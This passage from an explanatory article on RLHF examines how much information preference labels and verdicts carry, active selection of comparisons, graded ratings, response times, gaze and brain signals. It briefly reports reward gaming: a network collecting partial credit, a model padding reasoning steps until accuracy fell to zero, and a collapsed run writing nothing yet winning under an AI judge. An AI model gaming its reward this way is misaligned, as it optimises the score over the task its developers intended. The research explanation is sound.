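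Lower success rates make the comparison worse. Suppose each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, roughly as in pretraining. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs five such improvements to reach 100%, and during the first three a verdict carries at most 0.08 bits.

These are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that they may matter less than they seem. Much of the information in pretraining text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas a verdict on a task is nearly always relevant to that task. His best guess was that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, with fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining. The adapter experiments can't show whether he is right, because the models were trained and tested on the same kind of problem.

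### Choosing among existing behaviours

So few bits are enough mainly because the model has already learned the behaviour in pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model can write in 1,000 styles and the developer wants one. Specifying that style takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which 28 labels could in principle supply at 0.36 bits per label. Describing the style to a system that knew no language would take far more bits.

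In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much a developer has to add to a pretrained model by looking for the shortest program that would bring it to a given level of performance. The program could contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all compressed as far as possible. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on school maths to 72%. Without such programs, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 3% and 30%.

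The best performance at following instructions took slightly over 10 million bits. If every bit in a label were useful, 4,358 bits would correspond to about 12,000 labels, and 10 million bits to 28 million labels, which is far more than the public preference datasets contain. But these program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and later training makes it much easier to reach.

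Other evidence comes from measuring what a model absorbs from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this as

absorbed information = total surprise at n training labels, each measured before the model trains on it − n × average surprise at new labels after training

Suppose a model's surprisal on 100 training labels totals 40 bits, and after training it averages 0.15 bits per new label. At that rate, 100 labels would total 15 bits, so the model has learned 40 − 15 = 25 bits. If the labels were coin tosses, the surprisal would be one bit per label both before and after training, and the model would have learned nothing that helps with new cases.

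*Bits That Count* reports that, by this measure, bringing out an ability a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large part of the model's best performance.

Results from Gernitis fit this picture. Before training, the small Qwen model solved 30% of problems with one randomly sampled attempt and 54% when only one of four attempts had to be right. After training on right-or-wrong verdicts, it solved about 52% with a single attempt, always choosing the most likely next token. The test conditions differed, so the last two figures are only roughly comparable, but training seems mostly to have made the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes.

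Training on verdicts of success or failure doesn't work for a model that never succeeds. Every attempt is judged a failure, so the verdicts carry no information, and the model has no successful behaviour to reinforce.

### Bits about the right thing

The model's existing ability doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did better than supervised training in the 13-parameter experiment, since both started from the same model. One explanation is that the few bits a verdict carries concern the goal. A written solution to a maths problem contains the right method along with particular wording, layout and variable names, and supervised training teaches the model to imitate all of it. In reinforcement learning, variable names vary among successful and unsuccessful rollouts alike, so their effects tend to cancel out. A sound method is more common in the successful rollouts, so its effect accumulates.

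Morris and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, and their results support it. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. But the written solutions used in supervised training didn't come from the model itself, which may have made them harder to learn from. A fairer test would compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own correct solutions.

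The three rewards in the Stanford project also suggest that what the bits measure matters more than how many there are. The scores for each token supplied the most bits but produced the smallest improvement. They measured how closely the small model resembled a stronger one, while the verdicts measured whether its answers were correct.

The explanation is weaker for human preferences. A maths verdict depends almost entirely on whether the answer is right, although a lucky guess passes and a correct answer in the wrong format may fail. Biases that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers, don't cancel out over many rollouts, so RLHF can teach a model to write longer answers just as efficiently.

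### How a reward model reuses labels

A developer with 50,000 preference labels can train a reward model on them and then use it to score a million rollouts. Information passes first from the annotators to the reward model, then from the reward model to the policy. The limit of about one bit per episode applies to the second step, and the developer can compensate by generating more rollouts. The developer can increase the information passed in the first step only by collecting more or better human feedback.

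At 0.36 bits each, 50,000 labels hold about 18,000 bits about what annotators prefer. The reward model's million scores can't contain more information from the labels than that. Anything else they contain comes from the model's pretraining.

Reusing the same labels can still improve the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same human preferences between summaries. The first was ordinary DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels. In the second, the policy wrote 25 new summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the same labels ranked them, and the policy then trained on the best and worst. An AI judge preferred the summaries from the second method, even though both methods started from the same model and used the same training algorithm. The second method also improved a policy that had already been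 through ordinary DPO, without new human data.

By the data processing inequality, the new summaries cannot have added information about people's preferences. The benefit did not seem to come from the number of examples either, since nearly tripling the prompts hardly helped. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited labels, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the reward model scores highly. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking out its best summaries. Ordinary DPO apparently leaves some information in the labels unused, and a reward model can recover part of it.

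### Scores with more than two values

A reward model gives a graded score rather than a yes or no, so each rollout can carry more than one bit. If the policy can distinguish 16 levels of reward, each rollout can carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This speeds up the second stage, but the extra bits are about the reward model's scoring, not the annotators. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

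More detailed rewards can make training worse. In the toy experiment with numbers between 1 and 10, the network needed 19 attempts with right-or-wrong verdicts and 7,004 with a reward for getting close. It had learned to collect partial credit instead of finding the number. Similarly, when the model in the Stanford project received a score for each reasoning step, it wrote more and more steps until it ran out of space before giving an answer, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 48% to zero.

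### Rewards that software can check

When software can check answers, a developer can grade as many as its computing power allows. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million episodes. A fixed list of answers contains a limited amount of information, however often the software uses it, but developers can often generate new problems automatically.

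Human labels don't scale like this. At the pace and prices reported for Skywork-Reward-V2, 5.3 million human-verified labels would take 34 to 51 years and cost $0.5 million to $3.7 million. Each label would also carry less information than a reliable checker's verdict on an equally uncertain case.

A reward model, like a program that checks arithmetic, can score any number of rollouts at little cost. The program stays equally accurate throughout, but the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. More rollouts cannot correct this decline without new human judgments.

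## Choosing comparisons that teach more

Training needs new human judgments as the policy changes, and the developer decides which responses annotators compare. Many comparisons teach very little, either because one response is so much better that anyone could predict the choice, or because the two are so alike that the choice is random whatever people want. Active learning tries to pick the comparisons whose answers would teach the learner most.

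### The information gain of a query

Suppose a learner has several hypotheses about the reward and a probability for each. The information gain of a query, meaning a pair shown to an annotator, is the mutual information between the annotator's answer and the true reward:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given the reward)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, averaged over the hypotheses. A good query has an answer that the learner can't predict but someone who knew the reward could.

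For example, a developer thinks it equally likely that annotators care mostly about accuracy or mostly about friendliness, and can ask one of three questions:

| Query | Choose the first response if accuracy matters most | Choose the first response if friendliness matters most | H(answer) | E[H(answer given the reward)] | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and friendly, or inaccurate and rude | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
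| Two wordings of the same answer | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accurate and blunt, or inaccurate and friendly | 88% | 12% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Only the third question separates the hypotheses. If the annotator picks the accurate answer, the probability that accuracy matters most rises from 50% to 88%. Choosing questions only because their answers are unpredictable would rank the two wordings just as highly. Choosing responses for their dissimilarity, which Shen and colleagues measured when comparing datasets, would not be enough either, because the first pair is very dissimilar but doesn't help separate the hypotheses.

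In the earlier Fisher information calculation, evenly matched pairs were the most informative, but the learner didn't know the reward difference. Here both hypotheses already put the reward difference between the two wordings at zero.

Repeated labels carry overlapping information, so asking a second annotator the third question would add only 0.21 bits. Overlap is also a problem when a developer sends out many queries at once, because the highest-scoring ones may be near copies of each other. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore choose batches that are diverse as well as informative. Larger batches save computing time and let many people work in parallel, but the developer must choose every query in a batch before seeing any of the answers.

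### Easier questions for people

Much of this work began in robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues taught robots how people wanted them to move. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the robot kept a sample of weights that fitted people's answers so far.

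Volume removal, the leading method at the time, favoured questions whose answers seemed equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing someone the same movement twice is an optimal question by this standard, even though it yields the least possible information gain.

Information gain also favours questions that people find easy, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about their own answer. Suppose a car needs to learn how fast someone wants to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether they prefer 22 or 28 splits the range in half. Asking about 24.9 or 25.1 splits it at the same point but is much harder to answer, because no passenger could tell the two speeds apart.

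Information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, even when the simulated users could answer "about equal". The researchers also tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

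A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question uses up something, such as the person's time, the robot should stop once no remaining question is worth what it would use.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Choosing questions by information gain can still waste some of them, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the developer specify what the reward has to get right, such as the ranking of possible behaviours. It then picks questions that make the remaining plausible rewards agree on that. When a reward learned in one setting had to work in another, the method beat information gain by up to 85%.

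If the goal is only to know which response is better, a wide range of uncertainty may not matter. Suppose we know that response A beats B by 1 to 5 points of reward, and that the difference between C and D is between −0.5 and 0.5. The first range is wider, but only the second pair has an unknown winner. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, request labels for pairs like C and D, and report that this takes fewer labels than earlier designs. A developer who has to trade gains on some prompts against losses on others would still want to know how much better A is than B.

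An algorithm can also identify what is uncertain and still choose comparisons that don't resolve it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses algorithms that favour responses which might turn out to be very good. In one example, one response is good and two are equally bad. The algorithm keeps trying the bad ones because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one, but it compares them only with each other. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays poor for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

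Li and Yan compare responses from the current policy with responses from the version just before it. If every response were compared with one from a fixed, weak model, the weak model would almost always lose, so the answer would be predictable.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

A robot's reward may depend on a handful of weights, but a reward model for language has billions of parameters, which makes its uncertainty much harder to represent. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tackled this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They had 200,000 training prompts, collected one choice per prompt, and measured how often the trained model's responses won against the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. They compared four algorithms:

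| Algorithm | Source of the responses | When the models learn | Pair shown to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original model | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | From scratch at each replacement | Random |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses at random |
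| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the most uncertain outcome |

Online training often improves a policy for a while and then ruins it. To prevent this, the team changed the signal that tells the policy how much more likely to make a response. If the reward model gives the response a probability p of beating its rival, the signal is

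p − 1/2 + ε

The small positive number ε is called an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.6. Without the nudge, the signals for the response and its rival are +0.10 and −0.10. If ε is 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08, so training pushes the policy slightly more towards what it has written than away from it. With the nudge, online RLHF kept improving. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

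The team represented uncertainty by attaching an ensemble of 100 small predictors to the reward model. Each predictor sums the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The predictions should converge for responses similar to those already labelled, while the fixed random networks keep them different for other responses. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's size.

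The 16 responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs. Each predictor estimates the probability that one response would beat the other, and the algorithm picks the pair on which these estimates vary most. The variance is zero whether every predictor estimates 95% or every predictor estimates 50%, so this rule rejects both useless questions in the earlier example. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the algorithm chose "positive" against "Neutral". The pair with the least variance was "Positive" against "Positive sentiment".

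With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. The paper also projects that a million labels would match a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate after n labels:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are fitted numbers. The formula assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, so it rules out a plateau in advance. A billion labels is also 5,000 times more than the 200,000 prompts could supply.

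The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain at a million is closer to a guess, because small errors in the curves would change it greatly. Given the tenfold gain, a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230-fold, and a ratio of 2.6 about 5,200-fold.

### Fresh responses or better questions

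The tenfold gain results from several changes made together. Periodic RLHF outperformed offline RLHF, and comparing them best isolates the effect of fresh responses because they differ mainly in that periodic RLHF takes responses from newer policies. But periodic RLHF first replaces its response-generating policy after 25,600 labels. The two algorithms are the same up to 20,000 labels, so this comparison can't explain the gain at 20,000.

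Online RLHF also beat offline RLHF, but fresh responses may not explain the whole gain, because online RLHF also adds the nudge and continual updates. Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration better isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. Both algorithms generate 16 responses with the current policy and learn in much the same way, but online RLHF picks a pair at random, while information-directed exploration uses the ensemble to pick one. Information-directed exploration reached higher win rates with the same number of labels. Its reward model also had a more complex final stage, but the team found that this didn't help the other algorithms.

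Selection therefore seems to help by itself, though the tenfold figure reflects the combined effect of the whole method. Earlier work from the same group supports this. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that choosing queries by uncertainty reached high performance with far fewer queries. They kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model, so an improving policy couldn't have caused the gain. According to Asghari and colleagues, previous studies of active selection found two- to fivefold gains on narrower sets of prompts.

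### What human annotators would change

The labels in the DeepMind experiment came from a simulator, not from people. The simulator was a reward model built on the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses and drew a choice at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The noise in its choices had exactly the form that the learner assumed, and a single scoring function represented every annotator.

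If people were equally inattentive on every pair, all four algorithms would need more labels, but exploration might keep its advantage. Attention that varies between pairs is a bigger problem. Selecting pairs by the learner's uncertainty can't fix it, because that uncertainty doesn't measure how well people can judge a pair.

Where annotators' tastes are evenly divided, the predictors will eventually all predict an even split, and the system will stop requesting labels for those comparisons. The developer would then reach a compromise with fewer labels, but would not learn that the annotators formed two groups with different tastes.

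The simulator also judged the finished models, so the experiment is good evidence that exploration is an efficient way to learn the simulator's preferences, but weaker evidence that it is an efficient way to learn people's preferences.

In an older test with real human labels, none of three rules for selecting comparisons clearly beat random choice. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project. At each step, an algorithm picked one of 16 random comparisons and received its human label, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One of the rules, like DeepMind's, picked the pair with the greatest variance across an ensemble.

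Gleave and Irving suggest two reasons. First, people disagreed much more on some pairs than on others, so selecting pairs with unpredictable answers often meant selecting pairs whose labels were nearly random. Second, the ensemble was supposed to avoid such pairs, but its members had all started from the same pretrained model and were too similar. In a separate test where the true probabilities were known, the variance in the members' predictions had a correlation of at most 0.36 with their error.

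DeepMind's fixed random networks may keep the predictors more varied, and its algorithm chooses from newly written responses instead of an existing set of pairs. Only a trial with human annotators would show whether these changes are enough.

### Pairs that inform and pairs that train

The most informative pair may not be the best one to train on. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models answered each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and an AI judge usually chose between them. One rule, Infomax, picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, much as DeepMind's does. Two new rules pick pairs in which one answer could be far better than the other. These two rules did best overall, matching or beating earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

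This seems to conflict with information gain, because a large gap in quality makes the label predictable. But in DPO, a labelled pair not only reveals what annotators want, it also shows the policy what to write and what to avoid, and a wide gap makes the difference clearer. When the gap is wide, the label itself may be almost unnecessary. Another method in the comparison pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes that the large model's is better. It worked for DPO without any annotation, but not for training reward models.

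The two new rules worked for reward models too, perhaps because they still account for uncertainty. One of them picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, rather than the largest expected gap. DeepMind's algorithm handles the two purposes separately. The annotator sees the most uncertain pair, while the policy also trains on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, which need no human label.

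Selecting comparisons can also make results worse. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges for both labels and evaluation. Their rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, one model beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and in 66% after training on selected pairs. Most of the other differences between random and selected pairs were much smaller. Each training cycle took 20 times as long with selection.

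Selecting pairs did prevent some collapses. With one small model and one safety judge, training on random pairs lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by almost 10 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while training on selected pairs left it unchanged. In one collapsed run, the model ended up writing nothing, yet its win rate under the judge rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are already varied enough for random pairs to work well. But they tested only one rule for choosing pairs, which favors large predicted differences and so selects many pairs with predictable winners. Their result raises concerns about that rule and its cost, but it doesn't test choosing pairs by information gain.

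### Responses that share a beginning

Developers can also change how they generate the responses. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model write a tree of responses to each prompt, in which several responses share an opening and then branch, sometimes more than once. Annotators compare two complete responses from the tree and can ignore the text they share. When a model writes two responses independently, an annotator's choice might reflect the opening, the main argument or the ending. If the two share an opening, that rules out the first explanation.

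The paper's theory treats each label as a link between two responses, and similarity between responses as further links. A reward model can then compare responses that nobody has compared directly by following a chain of links. For varied tasks with limited data, trees reduce the uncertainty of these chains by a factor of up to the order of

log n / log log n

where n is the number of comparisons. This grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 4.3 for 20,000 comparisons and 5.4 for two million. In another case that the theory covers, where similar responses are already very reliable guides to each other, independent responses work better.

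Qiu and colleagues tested trees on conversation, school maths and summaries of dialogues, with about 20,000 comparisons per task for each method. Models trained with the tree data beat models trained with independent responses 74%, 63% and 58% of the time, respectively, an average of 65%. The text left to compare was also about a fifth shorter on average, though it was no shorter for summaries.

Shorter differences might help people notice what matters, which would save time and raise the attention multiplier. The experiment couldn't test this because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results.

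## Ratings, response times, gaze and brain signals

Developers can get more information from each choice by picking better comparisons. They can also record more than the choice itself, such as how much better one response seemed, how long the annotator took to decide, where they looked, or their brain activity. Most of these signals are meant to show how strong a preference is, which a single choice doesn't show.

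### Ties and graded preferences

Meta collected graded preferences for Llama 3 but, like Anthropic in its early work on Claude, used only part of the information. Its annotators chose among four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta treated the top two levels as the same in training and dropped every pair at the other two.

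They propose turning each answer into an estimate z of the share of people who would prefer response A. "A is better" becomes 1, a tie becomes 0.5, and "A is slightly better" might become 0.75. Training then uses the label smoothing described earlier, except that the annotator's answer sets the amount of smoothing. A tie moves the two rewards towards equality, and "A is slightly better" moves A's reward towards 1.1 above B's, the difference at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 75% of people prefer A.

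The method works as intended only if z matches the true share on average. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. An annotator who cautiously marks every clear win as "slightly better" would still make the reward model underestimate strong preferences.

To test the method, they used a large reward model to simulate annotators and trained two small reward models on the resulting labels. The one based on Llama scored 76.7% on the original RewardBench test with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

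However, the simulated annotators were unrealistically consistent. If 80% of people prefer A, 20% of the binary labels favour B. The three-level labels have the same average of 0.8, but 60% favour A, 40% are ties and none favour B. Real annotators who prefer B would still say so, and the gain would probably be smaller.

### Learning what "slightly better" means

Other developers have chosen numbers for each level by hand. Llama 2's reward model had to separate two responses by a larger margin when the preference was stronger, and Nvidia multiplied the loss by up to three. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use ordinal regression to learn the numbers from the labels. Their model places thresholds along the scale of reward differences:

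P(level k or lower) = σ(threshold k − reward difference)

Suppose a five-level scale has thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The model predicts that 27% of annotators will call A much better, 35% will call it slightly better, 20% will call the two tied and 18% will prefer B. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together until these predictions fit the data.

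The formula also shows that a finer scale helps more when the reward difference between two responses is larger. If the responses are equally good, even an infinitely fine scale would give only a third more Fisher information about the reward difference than a binary choice. If the difference is 3, so that 95% of annotators choose the better response, it could give about seven times as much.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose annotators used a seven-level scale, and tested them on two benchmarks. In the best case, a Llama model reached 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the best method with hand-picked numbers. Their main method beat the best hand-picked alternative in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, so its advantage is inconsistent.

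The same Llama model made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the average size of its errors fell from 3.8 points of reward to 0.5. The change in size is harder to interpret, because the method penalises large thresholds and may have shrunk the whole reward scale. On held-out pairs, the model predicted the annotators' exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

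### When annotators use the scale differently

Annotators may differ in what they mean by "slightly better" and "much better". Learned thresholds can correct for a habit that all annotators share, but not for these differences, because this model uses the same thresholds for everybody. To test the effect of such errors, Afsharrad and colleagues moved between a quarter and all of the labels by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They call this essentially unchanged, but the worst result had lost most of the method's four-point lead. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones did not make the model worse, but replacing larger shares gradually did.

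*ResponseRank* avoids the problem by comparing strength only within a group of similar judgments, such as those of one annotator. It sorts the group's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then fits the Plackett–Luce ranking model to the sorted list. For a strong preference with reward difference d₁ and a weaker one with difference d₂, the probability of the ranking is

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

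The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero, which always comes last. Training therefore makes both differences positive and the first larger than the second. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

In a test on MultiPref, ranking pairs by the annotators' own marks of slight or clear preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The paper suggests that people report the strength of their preferences inconsistently, and that too few judgments differed in their marks for the ranking to be useful. Ranking pairs by how many of four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each of those pairs needed four labels, so the method saves money only if the developer has already paid for the labels.

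### Strength from decision times

People tend to choose quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when two seem about equal. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a and B when it reaches −a. The rate v represents how much better A seems, and a represents caution. Cautious people decide more slowly but more consistently.

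The model implies two formulas:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

When v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2av. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

Consistent, fast choices therefore indicate a strong preference. The table shows the case a = 1. Its last column compares the Fisher information about v in a choice alone with the information in a choice and its response time together.

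| Rate v | Choose A | Mean decision time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Choices alone hardly distinguish the last two rows. In 10,000 choices, people would pick B about 25 times if v is 3 and about 3 times if v is 4. The mean response times differ by a quarter. It would take about 3,000 choices to tell the two cases apart with 95% reliability, or about 40 if response times were also recorded.

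Response times add much less when the two responses are close in quality. If annotators choose the worse response 16% of the time, as InstructGPT's agreement rate suggests, v is about 0.83 and a timed choice is worth only 1.5 untimed ones. Timing would help mainly when one response is clearly better and a developer wants to know by how much.

Response times could also help show whether annotators split evenly because the responses were evenly matched or because the annotators were careless. If they deliberated for a long time, the responses probably seemed equally good to them, but if they decided very fast, they may simply have gathered too little evidence. Response times cannot reveal a flaw that everyone overlooks, such as a bug, because annotators gather no evidence about it, however long they think.

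### Simulated times and real ones

Most of the evidence for using response times comes from simulations. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) studied algorithms that try to find a person's favourite option within a time limit by repeatedly choosing a pair of options to show them. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then simulated that person's answers. In all three datasets, algorithms that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than those that did not.

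A reward model needs a different method, because it usually sees each pair only once and cannot average the times for that pair. It could predict the mean time from similar pairs, but mistakes in that prediction would distort the rewards. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that largely cancels them:

loss = (y − (T − t) r₀ − r t)²

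Here y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the measured time, t is the predicted mean time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, and r is the improved estimate. Suppose t is 10% too low and r₀ is 10% too high. Then r would be 11% too high without the middle term, but is only about 1% too low with it. In simulations by Sawarni and colleagues, the method estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, including for pairs of AI-generated images from a real dataset, with simulated choices and times.

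Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used real response times from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive a random food from the pair they chose. A small language model was given some of a person's earlier choices and predicted the next one. With 16 earlier choices from people it had not trained on, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. For people like those in its training data, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.0%.

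Sun and colleagues also argue that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. Their proof applies to a simplified single-layer model, which can't undo the way choices compress large reward differences. A learner that could undo this compression would still be able to identify the rewards from unlimited Bradley–Terry choices.

Among these studies, only *ResponseRank* tested real human response times for judgments of text. In simulations, adding response times let its method match Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, using response times from 227 crowdworkers, the method performed poorly, even though it compared times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length.

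| Study | What people compared | Response times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Options from three datasets | Simulated from models of real participants | Fewer wrong favourites |
| Sawarni and colleagues | AI-generated images | Simulated | More accurate rewards |
| Sun and colleagues | Foods | Real | Accuracy up from 63.1% to 70.5% for new people |
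| *ResponseRank* | Chatbot responses | Real | No useful information about strength |

The paper attributes this to the extra time MultiPref's annotators needed to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities and justify their choices. Asking for more explicit feedback may therefore make response times less informative.

Reading time is probably an even larger problem. The drift-diffusion model covers only the decision, so a developer has to subtract the time people spend taking in the options. For pictures of food, researchers often treat that time as constant. The two answers about necklaces described earlier total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who reads 10% more slowly needs about 10 more seconds, which could easily hide a difference of a second or two in the decision.

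Inattention also distorts response times. A clear preference will look weak if the annotator answers the phone halfway through, and an arbitrary choice will look strong if the annotator skims both responses and clicks. The study of bandits warns that crowdworkers' focus varies and suggests using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Eye tracking and mouse position could also reveal which response someone prefers. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*) recorded both while 59 crowdworkers asked chatbots about topics such as public figures and events on Wikipedia. In 695 cases, the workers saw two responses side by side and chose one. The website logged the mouse position about ten times a second and used each worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

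The strongest clues included how long someone spent on each response and how far they read. Here, a long reading time suggests that the person prefers the response, whereas in the drift-diffusion model a long decision time indicates a weak preference. Neither interpretation is always safe, since an annotator may also linger on a response because something in it looks wrong.

| Information used to predict the choice | Accuracy |
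|---|---|
| Text of the question and responses | 55% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% |

The last three figures are probably too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the cases they later used to test the predictions. Without that selection, accuracy with mouse and gaze was 61%, still better than with text alone.

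Mouse data was most useful for long responses, because people had to move the mouse over the text to scroll. The mouse often stayed elsewhere while they read short responses, and gaze was more useful for those.

The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored responses from 1 to 10 before and after this training. The average score rose by 0.12 points with predictions from text, 0.35 with mouse data but no gaze data, and 0.19 with both. The most accurate predictions did not produce the largest gain, possibly because the gaze data was noisy.

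Training on the workers' actual choices raised the score by only 0.11 points. It would be surprising if predictions of people's choices were more useful for training than the choices themselves. The predictions may have helped more because they came with a level of confidence, so training could give more weight to the clear cases. But the researchers also used a different loss for the actual choices, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the mouse data.

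Human ratings offer some support, though the sample was very small and the raters agreed only weakly with one another. On 30 prompts answered by one of the models, people's scores fell by 0.41 points after training on predictions from text and rose by 0.38 with mouse and gaze data.

A predictor that needs mouse movements also can't replace an ordinary reward model, because it can score a response only after someone has read it. To score a million new rollouts, a developer would have to show people all of them or train a second model that works from text alone.

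### Brain signals

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied people looking at AI-generated images, rather than reading text as in Harada and Oseki's study. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten participants each viewed 130 images with the prompts that produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied.

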